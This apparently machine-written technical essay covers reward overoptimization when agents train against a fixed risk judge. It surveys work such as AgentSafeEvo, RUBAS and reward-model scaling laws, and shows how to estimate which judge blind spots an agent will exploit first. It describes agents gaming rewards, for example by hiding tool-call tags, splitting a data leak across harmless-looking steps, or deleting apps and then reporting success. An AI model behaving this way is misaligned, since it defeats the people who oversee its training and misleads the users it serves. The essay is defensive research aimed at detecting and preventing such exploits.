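# Overoptimization against a fixed risk judge in agent training, and how to refresh the judge

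## Risk judges in agent training and how agents come to exploit them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as reading files, sending email or moving money, by writing structured calls that other software executes. Developers can make agents safer with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, gets a numerical score for each attempt and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score has to reflect harm, it often comes from a second model, called the risk judge. The judge is fixed, or frozen, if its weights (learned parameters), prompt and decision threshold stay the same while the agent trains.

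Every judge makes mistakes, and an agent trained against a fixed judge can learn behaviour that scores well because of those mistakes. Past some point, a higher score may go with a worse true outcome, which researchers call overoptimization. The problem predates tool-using agents. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) traces it to work from 2022 and 2023, in which optimizing a learned reward degraded the objective the reward stood for.

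### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. It receives a task, which consists of a user's request and a set of tools, and works until it gives a final answer. A rollout is the complete record of one attempt, including the tool calls and their results. A reward function gives the rollout a numerical score, and an update then adjusts the policy's weights to make the text it produced in high-scoring rollouts more likely. The updated policy generates new rollouts, and the cycle repeats.

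A raw score is hard to use, because some tasks are simply harder than others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, gets round this by having the policy attempt the same task several times. It takes the reward r of each rollout, subtracts the mean μ of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

A = (r − μ) / σ

The result A is the rollout's advantage. The update reinforces rollouts with a positive advantage and suppresses those with a negative one. If all rollouts of a task earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. GRPO therefore learns only from score differences within a group, so a judge's errors harm training by creating or hiding such differences.

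Developers use models to judge harm partly because the tools in agent training are usually simulated. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in a sandbox where even the user is simulated. When the agent asks for confirmation, the software returns a random yes or no. Nobody loses money or files in such a sandbox, so there is no damage to measure, and someone or something has to infer the harm from the record. A program can check the simulated state, but only for harms a developer specified beforehand.

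The other part is the volume of rollouts. In *AgentSafeEvo*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained for 120 steps with a batch size of 64, five generated tasks per starting seed and eight rollouts per task. If the batch size counts seeds, that is 2,560 rollouts a step and about 307,000 in all, far more than people could read during training.

### AgentSafeEvo: two models learn, the judge does not

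The AgentSafeEvo pipeline sets an attacker against a defender, both starting from Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. The attacker first goes through supervised training on roughly 20,000 examples, half of them adversarial, because without this it cannot reliably write a coherent attack. In the reinforcement-learning phase, it receives a scenario, an intent and some tool definitions, and writes a whole task consisting of the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tools' replies. Any of these may contain the malicious element. For example, a retrieved document may include hidden instructions, or a tool's description may overstate what its results prove. The defender then attempts each task eight times.

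A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, judges every rollout. It receives the user's request, the tool definitions and the full record, including the defender's intermediate reasoning, and outputs two labels without explanation. The safety label is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe. The utility label is +1 if the defender completed the legitimate part of the request and −1 if it did not. The defender's reward is the sum of the two. The utility label discourages the defender from refusing everything, though a safe refusal of a wholly harmful request gets +1 on both labels. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's average reward on the task.

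Under the judge's prompt, one unsafe action makes the whole rollout unsafe, even if the defender later recovers. But the judge is told to answer "safe" when it finds only suspicious context, vague dual-use language or an ordinary low-stakes mistake. This leniency is a sensible guard against false alarms, but it is also the first place to look for harm that the judge lets through.

Nothing in the pipeline corrects such errors during training. Many reinforcement-learning set-ups penalize the policy for KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from those of the starting policy, but Wang and colleagues set the weight of this penalty to zero. Training the attacker does not help either. Under the reward formula, when the defender does harm that the judge misses, the defender gains a point and the attacker's reward falls. Training thus steers the attacker away from tasks that would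 expose the judge's errors and towards weaknesses that the judge already detects.

Wang and colleagues report no test of the judge's accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which describes automated loops for improving agents, suggests that a quick check on a few examples would not have been enough. The developers tuned a judge on 15 directories until it matched human labels exactly in 80% of cases, but the same prompt matched in 51.9% of cases on the full suite of 54 repositories.

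### Do the safety results depend on the judge?

Wang and colleagues tested the trained defender on four benchmarks, and what these can prove depends on how each one detects harm.

*Agent-SafetyBench*, by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024), has 2,000 test cases in 349 simulated environments. Its scorer is a fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which labelled 91.5% of 200 records correctly, compared with 75.5% for GPT-4o. The scorer did well on that test, but it is a model reading a transcript, and it comes from the same family as the training judge. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), tests attacks delivered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It runs real tools and then inspects the workspace, for example to see whether the agent altered a sensitive file, so its measurement doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

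The two remaining benchmarks are AgentHarm, which presents openly harmful requests and has hand-written grading rubrics, and AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in tool outputs. Wang and colleagues do not state how they detect a successful attack in AgentDojo. The numbers in the table are percentages of successful attacks, except for AgentHarm, which has its own harm score. Lower numbers are better.

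| Benchmark | What decides that harm occurred | Qwen3-8B before training | Trained against a fixed attacker | AgentSafeEvo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Fine-tuned Qwen model | 49.11 | 31.01 | 17.84 |
| AgentHarm | Hand-written rubrics | 50.37 | 30.00 | 6.53 |
| AgentDojo | Not stated | 22.20 | 6.71 | 6.18 |
| MCP Security Bench | State of the workspace | 60.43 | 38.64 | 31.25 |

The MCP Security Bench row is the most useful one here because the training judge's misreadings cannot affect its results. Successful attacks fell by about half, so the defender did become safer against attacks of that kind. It didn't achieve this merely by refusing, since on AgentDojo it completed 66.52% of user tasks under attack, up from 53.64%. Still, nearly a third of the MCP attacks succeeded. The benchmark also has only six attack objectives, and a workspace check cannot detect harms outside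 its list.

The fall was steeper on Agent-SafetyBench, about 64%. A scorer that shared the training judge's errors would produce a gap in this direction, because it would miss the same harm. The benchmarks' different attacks could explain the gap equally well. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much the scorer's errors overlap with the training judge's, so the low Agent-SafetyBench figure is weaker evidence than it looks.

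### Rules and rubrics as the source of reward

Two related systems compute the reward without a general-purpose judge. Sha and colleagues labelled each training case as benign, malicious or sensitive and wrote a rule for each label. For a malicious request, the agent earned its reward only if its output contained no tool-call tag. The policy soon learned to leave out the tag while still trying to invoke tools. Sha and colleagues then trained a classifier to recognize refusals and required a clear refusal as well.

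Their results also show that reducing the harms covered by the reward does not necessarily reduce other harms. They trained one set of agents only on threats from users and tested them on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which the threat comes from the tools. The larger agent, with 14 billion parameters, refused 97.3% of malicious requests in their own test, up from 5.6%, but its InjecAgent attack score worsened from 12.4 to 51.4. The effect was not consistent: on a harder version of InjecAgent, the same agent's score improved from 43.6 to 34.2, and the 7-billion-parameter agent improved on both versions. When the training also covered tool threats, the larger agent's scores fell to 3.0 and 1.2.

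*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives each training task its own rubric. GPT-5.1 writes the rubric once, before training, as a checklist about tool use, tool arguments, the final response and helpfulness. Ordinary programs check every item except refusal, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool. The safety classifier Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B detects refusal. *RUBAS* also subtracts 0.6 from the reward when the final response contains no reasoning, because a policy might otherwise drop its reasoning as a shortcut to satisfying the safety items. Neither group describes revising its rules, rubrics or classifier as the policy changes, so both rewards are as fixed as AgentSafeEvo's judge.

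Rubrics make a reward easier to inspect, but they have errors of their own. When people revised the rubrics for 200 tasks, the revised versions were generally stricter, which means that the originals had tended to let too much through. Even so, RUBAS did much better than a comparison run in which Qwen3Guard scored safety from the user's request and the agent's final reply alone. Starting from Qwen3-8B, the RUBAS agent failed 16.3% of Agent-SafetyBench cases and the comparison agent 31.8%. (The untrained model failed 61.1% here and 49.1% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so figures from the two papers do not compare directly.)

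In one case from RUBAS, a user asked a phone agent to clear unnecessary files and apps. The agent trained on Qwen3Guard's score deleted a camera app and a banking app, then reported success. The RUBAS agent asked which apps the user wanted to remove.

### True harm and judged harm

A made-up example of the same sort shows how a fixed judge can teach the wrong lesson. A user asks an agent to free 20 gigabytes on a laptop, and the agent makes eight attempts under AgentSafeEvo's reward:

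- In two rollouts it clears temporary files. This harms nothing but frees too little space, so the reward is +1 − 1 = 0.
- In four it deletes the user's photographs. The judge marks this unsafe but the task complete, so the reward is −1 + 1 = 0.
- In two it sets the backup tool to keep old copies for zero days, which frees the space by erasing the only backups. The judge takes this for a harmless change of settings, and the reward is +1 + 1 = 2.

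The group's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is about 0.87, so each backup rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others gets about −0.58. The whole update comes from the judge's mistake. An accurate judge would have given the backup rollouts 0 as well, so all eight would have tied and the policy would not have changed.

Six of the eight rollouts did harm (the true outcome), but the judge counted only four as harmful (the judged outcome). The judge's miss rate, the share of harmful rollouts of a given kind that it passes as safe, is zero for the deleted photographs and 100% for the erased backups. Erasing backups through a settings change is therefore part of the judge's blind spot, the kinds of harm that it reliably passes. If training continued until all eight rollouts erased the backups, the result would be overoptimization, with the average reward rising from 0.5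 to 2 and judged harm falling to zero while true harm rose from six rollouts to eight.

If one rollout had freed the space by removing old installers, it would also have earned 2, and GRPO would have reinforced it just as strongly. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of judges that check answers, states that training can reinforce an exploit only when the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. For example, some of those judges accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, but training can't reinforce that answer unless the policy writes it.

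Much of the evidence on how often real training ends badly comes from chat models. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained chat policies against a commercial safety judge that returns probabilities. In all 11 runs, the harm that the judge confidently passed became rarer, but mostly more slowly than the harm it caught, so the remaining harm was increasingly the kind the judge missed. For agents, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a simpler failure in a loop that rewrote an agent's prompt without changing its weights. The judge strongly favored certain keywords, and the loop settled on a prompt that wrapped every explanation in boilerplate full of them, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

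To limit overoptimization, developers test the judge before training on each kind of harm the starting policy produces. During training, they compare the judge's score with a measurement that isn't part of the reward. If the two diverge, they can add more judges or refresh the judge, which means revising it on the policy's recent rollouts and then continuing training. Finally, people audit the rollouts that passed, because agreement among models cannot reveal harm that all of them miss.

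## Why harm collects where a fixed judge errs

In the laptop example, a single update reinforced erasing the backups because the judge had mistakenly given that behaviour the highest reward. A training run repeats such updates many times. For the usual training objective, we can say exactly which mix of behaviours would score highest in the end, without following each update.

### The exponential formula

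The usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty of strength β on the KL divergence from the starting policy. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy shows behaviour y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training then tries to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The second sum is the KL divergence, so a larger β makes it more expensive to move away from the starting policy.

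*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the solution in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to one, so we add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) and gathering everything that is the same for all behaviours into one constant Z gives

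π(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

The best policy therefore weights each behaviour by its starting frequency times exp(reward/β), and Z scales the weights so that they add up to 100%. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) proves that this policy is the unique maximizer. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

If we compare two behaviours, Z cancels, and the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of exp((difference in reward)/β). This formula includes the reward and β but not actual harm. A reward advantage of 0.4 multiplies the ratio by about 7.4 at β = 0.2 and by about 55 at β = 0.1.

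### Three behaviours under one judge

Suppose an agent starts by working carefully in 80% of rollouts and taking risky shortcuts in the other 20%. The judge catches the shortcuts in 16% of all rollouts and misses them in 4%. Careful work leaves some of the task undone and earns 0.6. A shortcut finishes the task and earns 1.0, but the judge subtracts 1 if it catches the shortcut, which leaves 0. The table gives the best mix at several penalty strengths, with shares in per cent and KL in nats (natural-log units).

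| Policy | Careful work | Caught shortcuts | Missed shortcuts | All harm | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 20.0 | 0.52 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 85.4 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 14.6 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| β = 0.2 | 72.5 | 0.7 | 26.8 | 27.5 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.1 | 26.8 | 0.01 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 0.89 | 1.83 |

At β = 0.5 the training is still worth doing because it has reduced total harm. Missed shortcuts have more than doubled, but caught shortcuts have fallen by a larger amount. After that, there is hardly any caught harm left to remove, and missed harm can still grow a lot. A developer who watched only the judge would see steady progress, because the average reward rises and the judge's count of harmful rollouts falls in every row.

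If shortcuts completed no more of the task than careful work does, the rewards would be 0.6 for careful work and missed shortcuts, and −0.4 for caught shortcuts. At β = 0.2, missed harm would rise only from 4% to 4.8%, and total harm would fall from 20% to 4.9%. A weaker penalty would hardly change these figures, because missed shortcuts and careful work earn the same reward and so stay in their original ratio of 1 to 20. Missed shortcuts can therefore never exceed 4/84, or about 4.8%.

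The judge has the same blind spot in both versions, but it is dangerous in the first because harmful behaviour there helps the agent finish its task. Assessing the danger therefore requires knowing both how often a judge misses harm and whether the behaviour it misses helps the agent in this way.

### Concentration and escape

Lee and colleagues use "escape" for cases where the amount of harm the judge misses grows during training. They use "concentration" for cases where that amount falls but becomes a larger share of the remaining harm.

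The first version of the example is clearly escape, with missed harm rising from 4% to 26.8% at β = 0.2. The second only just meets the definition, and its rise of 0.8 points could easily be lost in the noise of a real experiment. Concentration requires the missed shortcuts to score slightly worse than careful work. Suppose the judge outputs a probability of harm and assigns these shortcuts a slightly higher one, so that their reward is 0.5 instead of 0.6. At β = 0.2, missed harm then falls from 4% to 2.9%, while its share of all harm rises from 20% to 96%. Lee and colleagues mostly found concentration in chat models when the judge's probability served as the reward.

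We can't tell which of the two is happening from the share alone. In both of the first two versions, a missed shortcut earns one point more than a caught one, so missed shortcuts make up 97% of all harm at β = 0.2. But total harm is 27.5% in one version and 4.9% in the other.

### What the example leaves out

The formula treats behaviours as separate entries in a table, but in a neural network, an update that makes one behaviour less likely also changes the probability of similar ones. An agent that unlearns deleting photographs, which the judge catches, may also become less likely to erase backups, which the judge misses. Missed harm could then fall even where the formula predicts a rise. Sha and colleagues' mixed results on InjecAgent show that this spillover is not guaranteed.

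The formula also describes where training would end up if it ran to completion, which it rarely does. Lee and colleagues used β = 0.001 in their main setting. At that strength, a reward difference of just 0.01 would eventually multiply the ratio between two behaviours by about 22,000, and even a slight scoring advantage for missed harm would be ruinous. Even so, missed harm fell in all 11 runs that used the commercial judge's probability as the reward. That may be because the runs stopped after 300 steps, because of spillover, or because the missed answers scored slightly worse than refusals. The results don't settle which, but missed harm grew in both runs where Lee and colleagues rounded the same judge's output to 0 or 1, which erases such small differences in score. (GRPO also divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so the β of a real run does not fit straight into the formula.)

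Real training can also turn out worse than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that with a small β, a network may collapse onto a few outputs that the judge accepts, because this is easier to learn than the full range of acceptable outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to maximizing the average reward, and says the KL penalty only counteracts it. If the few remaining outputs are shortcuts the judge misses, the agent could be more harmful than the table suggests.

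In the formula, a behaviour that starts at zero frequency stays there whatever its reward. Starting frequency therefore matters as much as the judge's error, and the product of the two is called exposure.

### Measuring the peak with a gold judge

In the table, harm fell at first and then rose as the policy moved further from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a curve of this shape in chat models. They needed the true quality of a very large number of answers, and human labels would have cost too much, so they used a model in place of the human labelers.

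This "gold" model was a 6-billion-parameter reward model, a network that gives an answer a numerical score. Gao and colleagues took 100,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a fixed proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy corresponds to the risk judge, and the gold score to the true outcome.

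Gao and colleagues optimized against the proxy with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is kept, so no weights change. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. They measured this distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted a simple curve for each method. The peaks below are derived from those curves using calculus.

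| Method | Gold score at distance d | Distance at the peak | Score at the peak | Whole gain lost at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | d(α − βd) | α/(2β) | α²/(4β) | α/β |
| Reinforcement learning | d(α − β log d) | exp(α/β − 1) | β·exp(α/β − 1) | exp(α/β) |

Here α and β are constants fitted separately to each method's measurements. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later declines. The gold score falls back to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

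Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing data up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 and found that the prediction held. The reinforcement-learning curve has weaker support. They chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted worse, and it can't be right close to the starting policy because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

One of their sample questions, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the decline. From ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado that stirs up sharp debris, and the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. Scores on single questions are erratic, and this one's gold score recovered at larger n. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

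### Random errors and systematic errors

Not every kind of judging error produces a peak. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise that is independent of the answer, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score is then a fixed fraction of the proxy score, measuring both from their averages:

fraction = Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

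If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of every gain on the proxy is also a gain in the gold score. Optimization is then inefficient but never harmful, because the gold score keeps rising with the proxy.

The measured curves do fall, so noise of this kind can't fully explain them. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps. A risk judge makes the corresponding error when it repeatedly passes a recognizable kind of harm, as it does with the missed shortcuts in the example. A judge that is wrong at random in 10% of cases may therefore be safer to train against than one that is wrong in only 4% but always about the same rewarded behaviour.

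### Bigger judges, more data

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Since β is in the exponent of the peak formula, even a moderate fall moves the peak much further out.

More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the proxies substantially, while going through the same comparisons four times didn't help.

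Gao and colleagues found that policy size made little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. But they tested only two sizes, and they warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. Today's agents are far more capable, so the result may not hold for them.

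They also suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out data would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for it. Later work with judges that write out their verdicts casts doubt on this. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges to compare short stories, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. Some judges reasoned before answering, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but the verdict-only judges trained the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained against the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had dropped to 501 by step 460, while the policy trained against the verdict-only judge peaked at 961.

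I would not conclude from this that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold judge was a verdict-only model, so it may favor some of the same outputs as the verdict-only judges, and a limited check with another judge was inconclusive. The finding on size is closer to that of Gao and colleagues. For a policy with 4 billion parameters, verdict-only judges kept getting more useful as they grew past 4 billion parameters, so there is no reason to limit the judge to the agent's size.

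### Later versions of the scaling law

Overoptimization can happen even without a separate reward model, because errors and gaps in a fixed set of preferences can have a similar effect to a judge's errors. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and its relatives rearrange the exponential formula so that the policy can learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on summarization, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Quality followed the same hump, and the curve d(α − β log d) fitted it well. When the penalty was weak, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

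Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat optimization as picking a good response from many whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the KL budget and M the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the gain in true reward is at most

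σ √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The K part comes from selection. The best of N normal draws lies about σ√(2 log N) above the average, and choosing it costs about log N in KL. The M part comes from ignorance. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about the rest.

The smaller term sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise that limit and risks overoptimization. The sensible KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats.

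To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The best gold score followed √(log M) closely, although log M fitted about equally well for the smallest proxy. They selected or reweighted responses sampled from a fixed model and trained no policies, so the rule still needs to be tested under reinforcement learning. It also can't be applied directly to a judge like AgentSafeEvo's, which is a prompted general model with no comparison count to use as M.

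### KL penalties and early stopping

If the true outcome peaks and then declines, the obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. A KL penalty and a shorter run are closely related ways of doing this. In an idealized run with no KL penalty, each update multiplies every behaviour's share by exp(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After t updates, each behaviour's share is proportional to its starting frequency times exp(ηtr), which is the exponential formula again with β = 1/(ηt). Such a run would pass through the rows of the three-behaviour table in order, and stopping it early would be the same as choosing a larger β. In AgentSafeEvo, which used no KL penalty, the number and size of the updates limited how far the policy moved.

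The measurements by Gao and colleagues are consistent with this. When they varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and a stronger penalty just made the policy settle sooner. At any given distance, the penalized runs had higher proxy scores but no better gold scores. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. In the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert instead states that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. He cites no measurement for this, so I give more weight to the experiment.

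Stopping at the right time also requires some measure of the true outcome. In a toy calculation in *Critical-State RL* (2026), the true reward peaks at step 10 while the visible reward keeps rising. A stopping rule applied to the true reward stopped at step 9.2 on average, and the same rule applied to the visible reward stopped at step 19.0. The delay lowered the true reward only slightly, from 0.560 to 0.547, but only because the visible reward flattened soon after the peak. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy scores eventually rose roughly linearly with d, so a developer who waited for a curve like that to flatten could stop far too late.

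A small KL is not a sign of safety, because KL measures how much the policy has changed, not whether it has moved towards careful work or into the judge's blind spot. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on legal reasoning got 50% of 84 held-out examples right at step 15 and 33% at step 45. The proxy reward rose over the same period, and the logged KL never exceeded 0.01. Gao and colleagues had already noted that a tiny but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour a great deal.

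One approach is to restrict the kinds of response the policy gives instead of its distance from the starting policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) does this by keeping the policy close to the kinds of response on which the reward model was trained. The method avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances than those at which ordinary KL penalties failed. It should help with errors on unfamiliar behaviour, but I see less reason to expect it to help with a kind of harm that is common in the judge's training data and that the judge has always misjudged.

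Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that several recent projects dropped the penalty for tasks where a program checks the answer, because it slows training and may bring no gain. They warn that dropping it when the judge is a model invites exploitation. In one of their runs, a small model trained on school mathematics, and its true reward collapsed even though the judge could see the correct answers.

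Ackermann and colleagues' own remedy penalizes large gradients to steer training away from places where a slight change in the output causes a big jump in reward. It prevented the collapse in that run. But the theory behind it covers only these sharp errors, and the paper does not show that the method avoids regions where the judge is wrong and its score is stable. A judge that rates every settings change as harmless could well have such a region.

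None of these restraints corrects the judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", since the policy still maximizes the same faulty score over a smaller range. In the three-behaviour example, no choice of β brings total harm below about 14.6%, whereas removing the reward for shortcuts brought it to 4.9%.

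### What long tool-use rollouts may add

All of these measurements come from single responses. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse, but didn't test this. The rest of this section is inference from how the training works.

The most obvious new risk is harm split across several calls that each look harmless. An agent could leak a client list by emailing it to an outsider, which any judge should flag. It could also export the contacts to a file, move the file to a project folder and later make the folder public. A judge like AgentSafeEvo's reads the whole record but could still miss this second leak, because its prompt tells it not to flag context that is merely suspicious, and each step has an ordinary explanation.

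Suppose the judge catches the email in 95% of rollouts and the divided version in 20%, and that both earn 1.0 for the task and lose 1 when caught. Their average rewards are then 0.05 and 0.8. At β = 0.2, the exponential formula multiplies the ratio of divided leaks to emails by about 43. If the agent began by emailing the list ten times as often as it divided the leak, it would end up dividing the leak about four times as often as emailing. The agent only has to produce the divided version occasionally by chance, without intending to hide anything.

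Longer rollouts could also make harm easier to detect, because the judge has more chances to flag it. If the judge had an independent 20% chance of flagging each of four harmful calls, it would flag at least one 59% of the time. So splitting harm across steps helps the agent only if each step looks harmless on its own and the judge fails to connect them. How often that happens in practice has to be measured.

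Rollout length also affects how to interpret a KL measurement. A rollout's total divergence is the sum of the divergences at all its tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time), but software may report the average per token instead. In the three-behaviour example, a total of 0.42 nats was enough to raise missed shortcuts from 4% to 26.8%. Over 20,000 tokens, that averages about 0.00002 nats per token, which would look like no change on a training dashboard.

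## Testing a judge before training against it

A developer can measure the risk of overoptimization before the first training update. This requires running the starting policy and the judge but no training, so correcting a lenient judge then takes far less compute than finding out that it is lenient at the end of a training run.

### How to calculate exposure

1. List the harmful behaviours that could plausibly come up in the training tasks. For an agent that manages files, they might include deleting documents, erasing backups and making a private folder public.
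2. Run the starting policy on a sample of the tasks and count how often each behaviour occurs.
3. Collect harmful rollouts of each kind and find the judge's miss rate on them, using the prompt, threshold and sampling settings it will have in training.
4. Multiply the two rates by the number of rollouts in a training step. The result is the number of wrongly rewarded rollouts to expect per step.
5. Start with the behaviour that has the highest number. Either improve the judge's handling of it or mask it, which means adding a rule that withholds the reward whenever the behaviour appears. Then recalculate.

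Suppose a step has 256 rollouts. The starting policy shows behaviour A in 0.5% of them and behaviour B in 3%. The judge misses A 80% of the time and B 30% of the time.

A: 256 × 0.005 × 0.80 ≈ 1.0

B: 256 × 0.03 × 0.30 ≈ 2.3

B is more likely to be the first exploit, even though the judge is much worse at recognizing A. A developer who had tested only the judge would have started with A.

The starting policy may show a behaviour too rarely to supply enough examples for measuring the judge's miss rate. Developers can make more examples by altering good rollouts. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, describes testing its judge this way, by changing correct actions in ways known either to preserve or to spoil the result. For the laptop agent, a developer could take a safe rollout and change only how many days the backup tool keeps old copies. A person also has to confirm the harm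 by reading the rollout or checking the simulated state, since a second model may share the judge's errors.

### Does exposure predict the first exploit?

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested the calculation on judges that compare a mathematics answer with a reference answer. The researchers chose 14 cheating patterns that involve no mathematics, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim that the answer is correct. The false-positive rate, which corresponds to the miss rate, was the share of 471 problems on which a judge accepted the cheat.

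The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, produced any of the 14 cheating patterns on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore added the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on its own correct answers, with some replaced by cheats. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how leniently the judges treated it.

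They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges, each time for 300 steps with 256 responses per step. They counted a pattern as exploited once judge-accepted wrong answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. In six further runs, they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited and one of exposure's two factors predicted the other.

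| Prediction based on | First exploit correct, 12 main runs | First exploit correct, 6 two-pattern runs | AUROC, 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0.937 |
| Starting frequency alone | 2 | 4 | 0.847 |
| Judge's average accuracy | – | – | 0.379 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance. By this measure, the false-positive rate alone predicts well which patterns get exploited. Adding the starting frequency helps most in predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the first pattern exploited had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest starting frequency.

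Exposure also roughly indicated how soon a policy would exploit a pattern. Policies received between 234 and 804 rewards for a pattern before it counted as exploited, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps this took. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. That figure is specific to this set-up and would change with the learning rate and the length of training, but it helps in estimating how many rollouts an audit needs. If a behaviour never appears in n rollouts, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 400 clean rollouts, that limit is 0.75%, and at that frequency a behaviour the judge always missed would have an exposure of 1.92. The researchers used 4,000 samples for each policy and difficulty level, which lowers the limit on exposure to about 0.19.

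The evidence comes from one small policy answering mathematics problems with whole-number answers. All the patterns were known in advance, and in the main runs the planted cheats replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples. In the three control runs without planting, the policy exploited nothing. The 12 successful predictions involve only three starting policies, so they are not fully independent.

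Unlike these cheats, an agent's harmful shortcut may actually complete the task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) rigged an arithmetic checker to accept any answer containing a chosen three-word phrase. Phrases that were rare at the start usually faded if they tended to appear with wrong answers, but could spread if they tended to appear with correct ones. A low exposure may therefore be less reassuring for behaviour that helps an agent complete its task.

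### Why exploitation happened on hard problems

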